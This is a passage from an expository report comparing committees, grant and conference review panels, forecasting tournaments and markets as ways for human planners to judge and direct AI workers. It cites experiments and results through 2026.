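Lombardelli and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of England, did make the comparison. In late 2001 they divided 170 students at the London School of Economics into 34 committees of five and had them play a similar game, steering output and inflation. Each student played four rounds alone, then eight in a committee, then four more alone. In the committee rounds, every member typed in an interest rate and the computer used the middle one. Members could see one another's votes but not who had cast them.

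Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. A rule built with knowledge of how the economy worked and when it had changed averaged 85, so committees closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between individuals and the rule. Individuals were a weak baseline, though, because some students started with badly mistaken ideas about the economy and earned negative scores. The individual average rose from 23 in the first round to 53 in the last. Part of the committees' advantage came from taking the median vote, which removes the effect of one or two wild choices. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to members learning from one another's votes.

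Committees appear to have done about as well as their best members. The best member of each committee averaged 65 when playing alone, slightly below the committees' 68. That difference is only weakly significant, and the 65 includes four early rounds when even the best player was still learning. When Lombardelli and colleagues judged members by the final four rounds only, committees no longer beat their best member, though they still beat the second best. This test is biased in favor of the best member, because whoever scores highest over four rounds has probably been lucky.

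Lombardelli and colleagues still favour committees because it may be hard to know in advance who the best member will be. This is a good argument when the members are students who have just met, but a weaker one when they are planners with a long record, because their employer can look up who has been right.

### Talking, and when it helps

The Bank of England experiment also tested whether discussion helped. Each committee played four rounds where members could talk and four where they had to stay silent, in random order. Committees averaged 67 when they could talk and 69 when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

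*Committees versus individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2002), an earlier and fuller account, offers an explanation. All five members saw the same figures, so nobody had facts to share, and the votes on the screen already showed what the others thought. To check this, the team changed the game so that each member received a private signal, up to two periods late, that the economy had shifted. A member who got the signal early could then warn the others. In this version the talking committees averaged 73.4 and the silent ones 65.2. Only 15 students in three committees played it, too few for a proper test, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits the 1999 chess match, in which the World Team's discussions were valuable because different people had found different moves.

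If this is right, a planning committee could skip many of its meetings. When everyone has read the same report, members can vote separately, look at the other votes and vote again, which takes minutes. Meetings are worth the time when members know different things. Lombardelli and colleagues, however, expect discussion to matter more in real policymaking, which is much more complicated than the game, and the earlier trials on Bank of England staff gave a different result.

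### Bigger committees and appointed leaders

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, ran the interest-rate game again with 252 students at Berkeley, this time in groups of four or eight. Groups beat individuals by 86.6 points to 81.1, a wider margin than at Princeton. (The Berkeley students were weaker players on average, and weaker players seem to gain more from working in a group.)

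Groups of eight scored only 2.3 points more than groups of four, and the gap shrank to 1.3 points after allowing for members' ability. Most of the remaining gap seems to have come from patience, as the larger groups changed the interest rate slightly less often and so incurred fewer penalties. Correlated errors would produce a pattern like this. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, a group of four is equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, and a group of eight to about 2.6, with twice the labour.

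About half of the groups had a leader, the student who had scored highest when playing alone. The leader reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups with leaders scored 0.8 points lower than groups without, or 0.2 lower after adjusting for ability, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

Students who did well before the group rounds tended to do well after them, so the leaders' high scores were not just luck. The leaders had outscored their colleagues by 10.8 points on average, which implies that a typical leader had scored about 86 alone. The groups they led also averaged about 86. This calculation is rough, and the groups had more practice by then, but it suggests, as the Bank of England's figures do, that a small committee roughly matches its best member.

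| Experiment | Average individual | Group | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 83.7 | 86.8 | Not reported |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 85.3 | 88.3 | Not reported |
| Interest rates, London | 41 | 68 | 65 |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 81.1 | 86.6 | About 86 |

*Average scores out of 100. The London game had a harsher scoring rule. The last figure is an estimate from the leaders' margin over their colleagues.*

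Blinder and Morgan warn against concluding that leaders are useless. The leaders in their experiment led a group of strangers for part of a 90-minute session and could not give orders or divide up the work. Everyone looked at the same screen, so there was nothing to coordinate. In the chess match, by contrast, Irina Krush had weeks to earn her authority and plenty to organise.

### Two committees for the same papers

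The student committees saw the effect of each decision almost immediately, their members all wanted the same thing, and a computer showed them how well they were doing. Committees that choose research lack most of these advantages, and their job is closer to that of a planner who decides which projects deserve a team of AI workers.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its choice of papers depends on which committee reviews them. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

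*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test at the 2021 conference, which had more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the 882 papers in the experiment, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Again, one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted.

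Some of these disagreements concern papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if we count near misses, such as a borderline acceptance and a rejection, as agreement. But the committees agreed least on the most important choices. One picked 29 papers for special honours and the other picked 25, with only three in common. They agreed just as little about which papers raised ethical problems, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a committee to stop AI workers from acting unethically. One committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with only three in common.

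Discussion only slightly increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 after the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency in the 2014 results to the reviewers' scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, almost exactly half of the remaining variation in scores came from personal opinions that other reviewers did not share.

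Agreement wouldn't prove that the committees were right because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper. So seven years later, they checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. They found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the 414 accepted papers, but they did find one among 680 rejected papers that they traced to publication elsewhere. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

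The contrast is probably somewhat overstated. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation is harder to find within a narrow range. Citations are also a crude measure, because papers on fashionable topics get more of them. Even so, if a committee's scores had no visible relation to success among the plans it approved, they would be a poor guide to which of those plans should get the most resources.

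### How grant panels reach agreement

Grant panels judge research before anyone has done it, which makes them a better comparison for a planner than conference reviewers. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, three reviewers read each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses the better-scoring half of the applications. The three reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members normally choose a score within that range. The panel's average score then goes to an advisory council, which considers how well the research fits the NIH's priorities, as *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* explains.

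Real grant-review panels meet in private, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four mock panels for *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They recruited 42 scientists, gave them real cancer-research applications and filmed the meetings. Members spent about 15 minutes on each application, as they would at the NIH.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation by two of the team, Carnes and Pier (2017), gives the figures. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. So each panel reached a fair degree of agreement, but on a different answer from the other panels.

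The films suggest how this happened. Members often discussed what a score should mean, and sometimes challenged a colleague whose score seemed too generous given their criticisms. In this way each panel developed its own standard. Panels that did more of this converged more, though a correlation across four panels is weak evidence. To the members, the result must have looked like successful deliberation.

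The students in the urn game also agreed quickly, but they soon learned from the urn whether they were right. A grant panel gets no such feedback, and agreement among its members is weak evidence that its verdicts are reliable. To measure that reliability, the organizers have to have a second panel judge some of the same submissions, as NeurIPS did.

A later paper on the same 25 applications, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the applications' quality, in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that one reason was that each reviewer turned weaknesses into a score consistently, but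 different reviewers did it in different ways.

These studies make panels look worse than they are, because all the applications were good. The NIH had funded 16 of the 25 on the first attempt and the other nine after revision. Reviewers agree more when quality varies. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones. Having more expert reviewers didn't help.

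Some funders report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to an EU research programme and found that the three raters' scores were typically about five points from their average on a 100-point scale. This need not contradict the American results, because five points hardly matter between an excellent proposal and a bad one but can decide which proposals get funded when there isn't enough money for all the good ones.

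Choosing different reviewers would probably not solve the problem. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for the effects of factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small. Their *Registered report protocol* also sensibly argues that funders should want some disagreement, since no reviewer knows a whole field and each brings something different. This supports averaging more reviewers' scores, provided the reviewers disagree because they know different things and not because they use the scale differently.

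### Do panel scores predict anything?

Review committees' scores predict a little about how well the research they fund will do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to pay for science, describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The analysis compared applicants with similar publication and funding records, so the scores added information that an administrator couldn't have got from a CV.

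A reanalysis of the same data was less favourable. Nearly all of the predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. There was essentially none between 2% and 20%, and the NIH usually has to draw its funding line between 10% and 20%. If we took a more successful and a less successful grant from the top 20% and guessed that the one with the better score was the more successful, we would be right about 54% of the time.

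Reputation may partly explain even the results for the top 2%, if famous scientists attract both high scores and citations. The figures also cover only funded grants, so they don't show what rejected applicants would have discovered. A brilliant idea that every panel disliked would be missing from the data, and a plan like Move 37 in the AlphaGo match could be missed in this way.

### Four months for an answer

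Panels of this kind take a long time. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors submitted their papers by 28 May, saw the first reviews on 3 August and learned the decision on 28 September. More than 9,000 unpaid people took part and wrote at least 26,000 reviews. An NIH panel of 12 that spends 15 minutes of a meeting on an application uses three person-hours, not counting the reading.

In the four months NeurIPS took to process its papers, an AI worker that finishes a subgoal in an hour could finish nearly 3,000 subgoals. But NeurIPS handled 9,122 papers at once, or about 74 a day, so it got more done than the delay suggests. A committee like this could therefore direct many workers if their projects were large and unrelated and the workers could wait for their instructions in one batch. It would be too slow to direct even one worker whose next step depended on the result of the last.

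AI has recently removed much of the delay in reviewing, though not in deciding. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, where a system built on leading models reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones on measures including technical accuracy and suggestions about the research.

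This is impressive, but people's preferences don't show that the AI reviews predict which research will succeed, and human reviews predict it poorly. If one system reviews every paper, its standards will be more uniform than those of 8,000 people, but its errors may be correlated, with the same mistake repeated across all 22,977 papers. Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency because it can stop a process from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

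A more cautious approach uses AI to check the human reviewers. In 2025, a language model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews at ICLR, a third machine-learning conference. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) cites this as proof that such feedback can fit into a live conference. It proposes that AI should look for unsupported claims, omissions and scores that don't match the reasoning, while people continue to decide. Checking scores against the reasoning could help with the problem that Pier and colleagues filmed. The proposal still needs proper trials, including a check on whether reviewers simply defer to the AI. If people keep the final decision, the process will still move only as fast as their discussions.

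### Why one kind of committee works better

The obvious difference is feedback. A student at Berkeley managed 36 simulated economies in about an hour and a half and saw the results of every move. Cortes and Lawrence needed seven years to find out how their committee had done, and by then its members had judged many more papers without knowing the results.

The aims differ too. Blinder and Morgan gave all their students the same written goal, but they note that real central bankers may disagree about how much weight to give inflation and unemployment. Reviewers of research disagree about more than that. One may care about novelty and another about rigour, and both can be right. When NeurIPS asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, they disagreed about which of two papers was better around a third of the time. Co-authors know their papers as well as anyone could, so more careful reading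 by reviewers would not remove all of the disagreement.

Without an agreed aim there can be no score, so a committee can't find out which of its members to trust. The London students had a best member to compare themselves with, but nobody can say who the best member of a grant panel is. These differences usually occur together and no experiment has separated them, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

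Some of the work of directing AI workers is like the interest-rate game. If a subgoal is to make a program pass a reliable set of tests, the planners will know within the hour whether it succeeded, and they can improve with practice. Deciding which of 20 research programmes deserves a thousand workers for a month is more like a grant panel's work. MONA makes planning more like a grant panel's work too, because planners must give approval before they see the outcome. They could still practise on finished human projects with known results, as the students practised on simulated economies.

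Panels are fairly good at recognising bad plans but hardly better than chance at ranking the good ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that making NeurIPS more selective would make its choices more arbitrary, but that it could accept rather more papers without this effect. The evidence suggests that when AI labour is cheap, a panel could reject the bad plans and let the workers try several of the others, whereas a funder with a fixed budget would have to choose among them.

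## Forecasting tournaments and the pooling of predictions

A planner who puts one task before another is predicting what each will lead to. Grant panels make similar predictions but rarely find out whether they were right. In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to dozens or hundreds of future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Tournaments are therefore a good place to measure how much pooling predictions improves their accuracy.

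### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-led teams recruited volunteers and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. After the second year, IARPA continued to fund only the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

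*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes those first two years, which covered 199 questions. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. The volunteers all had degrees and had taken about two hours of tests to get in. They earned $150 to $350 a year regardless of their accuracy, so the main reward for being accurate was a place on a leaderboard.

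The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone might give an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

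Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.6 by claiming to be certain.

### Training, teams and selection

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working to measure their effects separately. Some took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined online teams of up to 15 people (25 in the first year) who shared news and debated their reasons. At the end of the first year, the project took the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

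| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

*Average Brier scores by when in a question's life people made the forecast. Lower is better.*

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over all four years, which is a small gain but a good one for the time it took.

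Teams helped more, partly because members could see other people's forecasts. In the first year, a separate group worked alone but could see how the crowd's forecasts were distributed. Among trained forecasters in a question's last week, the average score (lower is better) was 0.29 for those working alone without the crowd's forecasts, 0.23 for those who could see them and 0.19 for those in teams. The London students who voted on interest rates in silence also did well, though they saw only one another's votes.

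Superforecasters did best by a wide margin. Their second-year scores did not slip back towards the average, as they would have if luck had put them at the top. How much of their lead came from talent is harder to determine, because the project put all its best performers on elite teams and left none working alone for comparison. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But frequent updating can't explain their lead in the first week, when they scored 0.25 and trained teams scored 0.40 (lower is better).

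The first column matters most to a planner, who has to choose before the evidence comes in. An untrained person working alone scored 0.46 in that column, only slightly better than answering 50% to every question.

These are all individual scores, before any pooling. Working in teams made forecasters more accurate, but it also led them to make the same errors. In 2011, for example, forecasters had to predict whether government forces would be in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams' reasoning was sound, even though the unlikely outcome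 occurred, but averaging their forecasts would not have helped because they had all reasoned the same way.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) count more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on the 199 events, or over 750 per event. If each forecast took ten minutes, that is about 125 hours of work per question. A team of 12 superforecasters, at their usual rate, would have made about 80 forecasts on a question, which would take about 13 hours. Anyone who pays for forecasts by the hour would do much better to find the right dozen people than to add hundreds more.

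### Pooling one question, step by step

The project's best formula for producing its official forecasts gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and then "extremized" the result, which means pushing it away from 50%.

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a supplier will deliver a part by June, and four forecasters answer 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The plain average is 65%.

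The last two have much better track records, so the planner counts each of them three times. The weighted average is (50 + 60 + 3 × 70 + 3 × 80) / 8 = 70%.

To extremize a probability p, a common formula is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1 that sets how hard to push. With a = 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and 70% becomes 84%. If the part arrives, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.05. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.43. The push pays off on average if events of this kind happen more than about 77% of the time.

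Moving the average forecast further from 50% makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters would each have said 50% at first. Each then finds a different clue that is 7/3 times as likely to turn up if the part will arrive on time as if it won't. All three now say 70%, so their average is 70%. But someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds, get 343 to 27 and say 93%. Each forecaster was right to be cautious given what they knew, but the average stays at 70% even though the group has three times as much evidence as any one of them.

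If all three had read the same e-mail from the supplier, there would be only one clue, and 70% would be the right answer. In this example, the right value of a is 3 when the clues are separate and 1 when there is only one. Forecasts from a team that has shared its evidence should therefore need less adjustment than forecasts from the same number of strangers, and those from the students who watched the same draws from an urn should have needed none.

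The formula also assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose this supplier is on time only 20% of the time, and three forecasters each see a separate clue that raises their estimate to 40%. Together the clues justify an estimate of about 83%, but the formula with a = 2 would instead lower the average from 40% to 31%.

Extremizing helped even though Mellers and colleagues found their individual forecasters slightly overconfident. When forecasters claimed to be 100% sure early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. But the average of overconfident forecasts can still be too moderate, because extreme answers on either side cancel and leave a figure near the middle.

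In practice, forecasters fit the weights and the value of a to past questions with known answers. A planner who has scored only a handful of questions would be guessing at both.

### The best forecaster, before and after

If each of 1,000 forecasters has a 1% chance of beating the pooled forecast by luck in a given year, about ten will do so. Comparing the pooled forecast with the best forecaster's is therefore fair only if the planner could have picked that forecaster in advance.

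The superforecasters show that a group of good forecasters can be chosen in advance. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row across hundreds of questions. Picking the single best forecaster is much harder. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions. The top forecaster averaged 25.3 points and the lowest 18.6, but the margin of error on each average was at least six points, so the leader may just have been lucky.

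The same tournament provides an unusually clean test of pooling AI forecasts. Metaculus ranked 173 AI systems, which it calls bots, on one set of questions and tested them on another. Bots can't get help from a person on individual questions. Scores are relative to the pooled professionals, with zero meaning equal and negative meaning worse. The top-ranked bot scored −4.51, and pools of the top two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger pools did worse, and the pool of all 173 was clearly worse than the pool of the top ten. The differences among the small pools are within the noise, and the difference between them and the best bot may be too.

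Indiscriminate pooling also lowered scores in a later tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08.

Pooling seems to improve slightly on the best forecaster one could have identified, provided the pool contains only good forecasters. It also helps if their predictions differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of AI models on Metaculus questions and found that many leading models made nearly the same predictions, so adding another helped little. Grok 4 improved the pool more than its own accuracy would suggest because its predictions were less like the others'. Correlated errors again limit the gain from pooling, but here the person assembling the pool can check the correlations before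 choosing its members.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems improved quickly at forecasting, and by late 2026 the best were about as good as the best people. Since 2024, Metaculus has run a contest between a team of top bots and a team of professionals, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
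|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

*Average score per question against the professional team. Zero means level.*

Individual professionals still do well. In summer 2026 four of the ten beat every single bot, though nine had done so in the spring.

ForecastBench, the other main comparison, asks about events on prediction markets and about figures in public databases, such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events. That spring,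 the best AI's Brier score on those questions was still about 50% worse than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that a statistical extrapolation has to cover the two years since. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, and the institute has planned a new round with superforecasters. The criticism doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where current professionals answered the same questions as the bots. AI systems also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville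 works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

These systems mostly pool forecasts too. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. In effect, the software does the institution's work without the need to schedule meetings. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, which would be far too slow for most decisions about AI workers.

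### Whether people still improve an AI forecast

Adding human forecasts to those of AI models used to improve accuracy. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a study of GPT-4 and Claude 2, found that showing the models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17 to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better, probably because the models gave the human figure too little weight or used it inconsistently.

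Later results are mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus on busy prediction markets, although a blend of the two beat the consensus alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict, before the results were known, which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. Neither pooled human forecasts nor human-AI teams beat the best single model. That model seems to have been identified as the best from its results in the same contest, which makes it a harsh benchmark. Still, individual evaluators fell well short of it, with correlations between their rankings and the actual ones ranging from 0.04 to 0.45.

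Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain why combining human and AI forecasts can help less than expected. They consider someone who sees both forecasts but doesn't know how good the AI is, and ask when a rule for using the AI's forecast is guaranteed to help. A cautious rule always helps if human and AI errors tend to go in opposite directions. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, help is guaranteed only if the AI is good enough, and the person's own judgment poor enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

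In practice, the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 models on ForecastBench questions was 0.96, and the cautious rule left accuracy unchanged. The correlation probably overstates how alike the forecasts were, because when an unlikely event happens every forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The raw human forecasts in this sample were also worse than answering 50% every time, a strange result that makes this half of the study hard to trust. In a second dataset, of forecasts for the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining human and model forecasts cut the squared error by about 3%. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer made its errors negatively correlated with people's, and the reduction rose to about 6%.

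People and AI may still make different mistakes. In spring 2026 the Metaculus professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, and the total scores were nearly equal. An average of the two teams' forecasts might therefore have beaten both. Overall, though, people now seem to add little to a forecast, and most of these studies used models older than those that have caught up with professionals. It is probably still worth asking a person who knows something the AI can't look up.

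### From a forecast to a plan

A diplomat who knew in October 2011 that Berlusconi was likely to fall still had to decide what to do about it, and the tournament could not help with that decision. IARPA supplied the questions, and the volunteers chose only which ones to answer. They were like chess players voting on moves that someone else had proposed. One teenager with a pocket chess set came up with the World Team's new queen move at move 10, and no method of averaging votes would have produced it.

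There is very little evidence on whether crowds are good at thinking of questions. One reason is that a Brier score shows how good an answer was, but there is no comparable measure of whether the question was worth asking. So nobody can pick out the best questioners and put them in elite teams. AI systems such as Cassi's write their own sub-questions, which presumably helps, but only to answer a main question that somebody has already chosen.

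Planners also need conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if they take a step with what will happen if they don't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, even though it had caught up on ordinary ones.

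Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Software projects that get extra engineers may well finish later than projects that don't, because managers add engineers to projects that are already in trouble. A forecaster who correctly predicts this pattern has not shown that extra engineers cause delay. The same problem affects markets whose prices depend on a decision. One remedy is to ask many narrower questions, so that forecasts can be compared for projects that are alike in everything except the extra engineers. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human crowd, but an AI could answer them all at a somewhat higher cost. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

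Experiments are a cleaner test because random assignment isolates the effect of a step. In the 43 randomized social science experiments that Byun and Wilder used, people predicted better than the AI, with a squared error little more than a third of the model's. Rescaling the human forecasts could alone halve their error, which means that people had consistently misjudged the size of the effects. A correction learned from earlier experiments would have fixed that, but averaging more people's forecasts would not.

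The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. Real plans can't be replayed this way, but the researchers can at least use the game to test whether a forecaster can tell a cause from a coincidence.

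### Forecasts several years ahead

Most of the tournament's questions closed within months. The best forecasters have a less impressive record when they predict years ahead, at least on fast-moving subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores some predictions from a large 2022 tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology.

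These questions are closely related, so the errors on them are more like one or two big mistakes than many small ones. Still, specialists did better than people chosen for their accuracy on other questions. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for wars and elections but badly for something without precedent. They had not fully adjusted by 2026. That summer, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous open questions in mathematics) within the year, but it did solve one.

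*The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts, with horizons from hours to years, and found the prices well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

A planner needs forecasters with good resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. If 30% of research projects succeed, someone who says 30% about every project is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a planner choose between them. Superforecasters did better than other forecasters mostly because their resolution was better, but resolution is lower for events further in the future. Even superforecasters scored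 more than three times worse in a question's first week than in its last.

Long horizons also rule out most of the methods that made pooling work, because those methods depend on scored forecasts. The Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters by scoring 85 questions in the first year, and setting weights or deciding how much to extremize requires similar results. If questions take five years to settle, a planner would wait five years for the first results, and by then the AI workers, and quite possibly the forecasters, would be very different. Planners could still train forecasters and take a simple average, but neither improved accuracy as much as selecting the best forecasters did.

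A common workaround is to forecast early signs instead of the final outcome. A planner who hopes for a working drug in ten years can ask whether a compound will pass a particular animal test by March, then score the forecast that spring. This gives the planner early feedback, but it is useful only if passing the test makes a working drug more likely, and somebody has to think of the right test.

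## Markets that price plans

A market pools judgments without anyone having to score the forecasters or set their weights. People who think a price is too low buy, people who think it is too high sell, and those who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence. A planner can look up the resulting price at any time. Some economists would go further and choose the plan based on these prices.

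### Hayek's case against the central planner

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner could never collect the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of this knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. It changes daily and is lost when turned into statistics. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on it.

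That person still needs to know how the rest of the economy is changing, and prices summarise those changes. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarcer.

Hayek was more cautious about scientific knowledge, allowing that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command it, though someone would then have to choose them. And ordinary prices exist only for things people already trade. Nobody quotes a price for a plan to rewrite a bank's payment software, so a firm that wants such a price has to create it.

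AI may weaken Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that AI can turn a lot of local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and can also process far more of it than a human manager. In their model, once local knowledge is transferable, central control is sure to beat local control if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local sites and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. Coordination by headquarters with other sites multiplies the yield of a local manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated yield that the manager could get without headquarters. With 100 sites and α = 0.5, λ has to be about 15 to meet the condition if headquarters can follow only ten sites, but about 1.5 is enough if it can follow all 100.

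Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence largely from retailing and older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and which varieties to bake. They expect decisions to remain local where cases are rare and data scarce, or where a reply from the centre would arrive too late.

None of this helps a human planner much, because the added capacity belongs to the AI system at the centre. A committee that has to understand the plan still reads no faster than it did in 1945.

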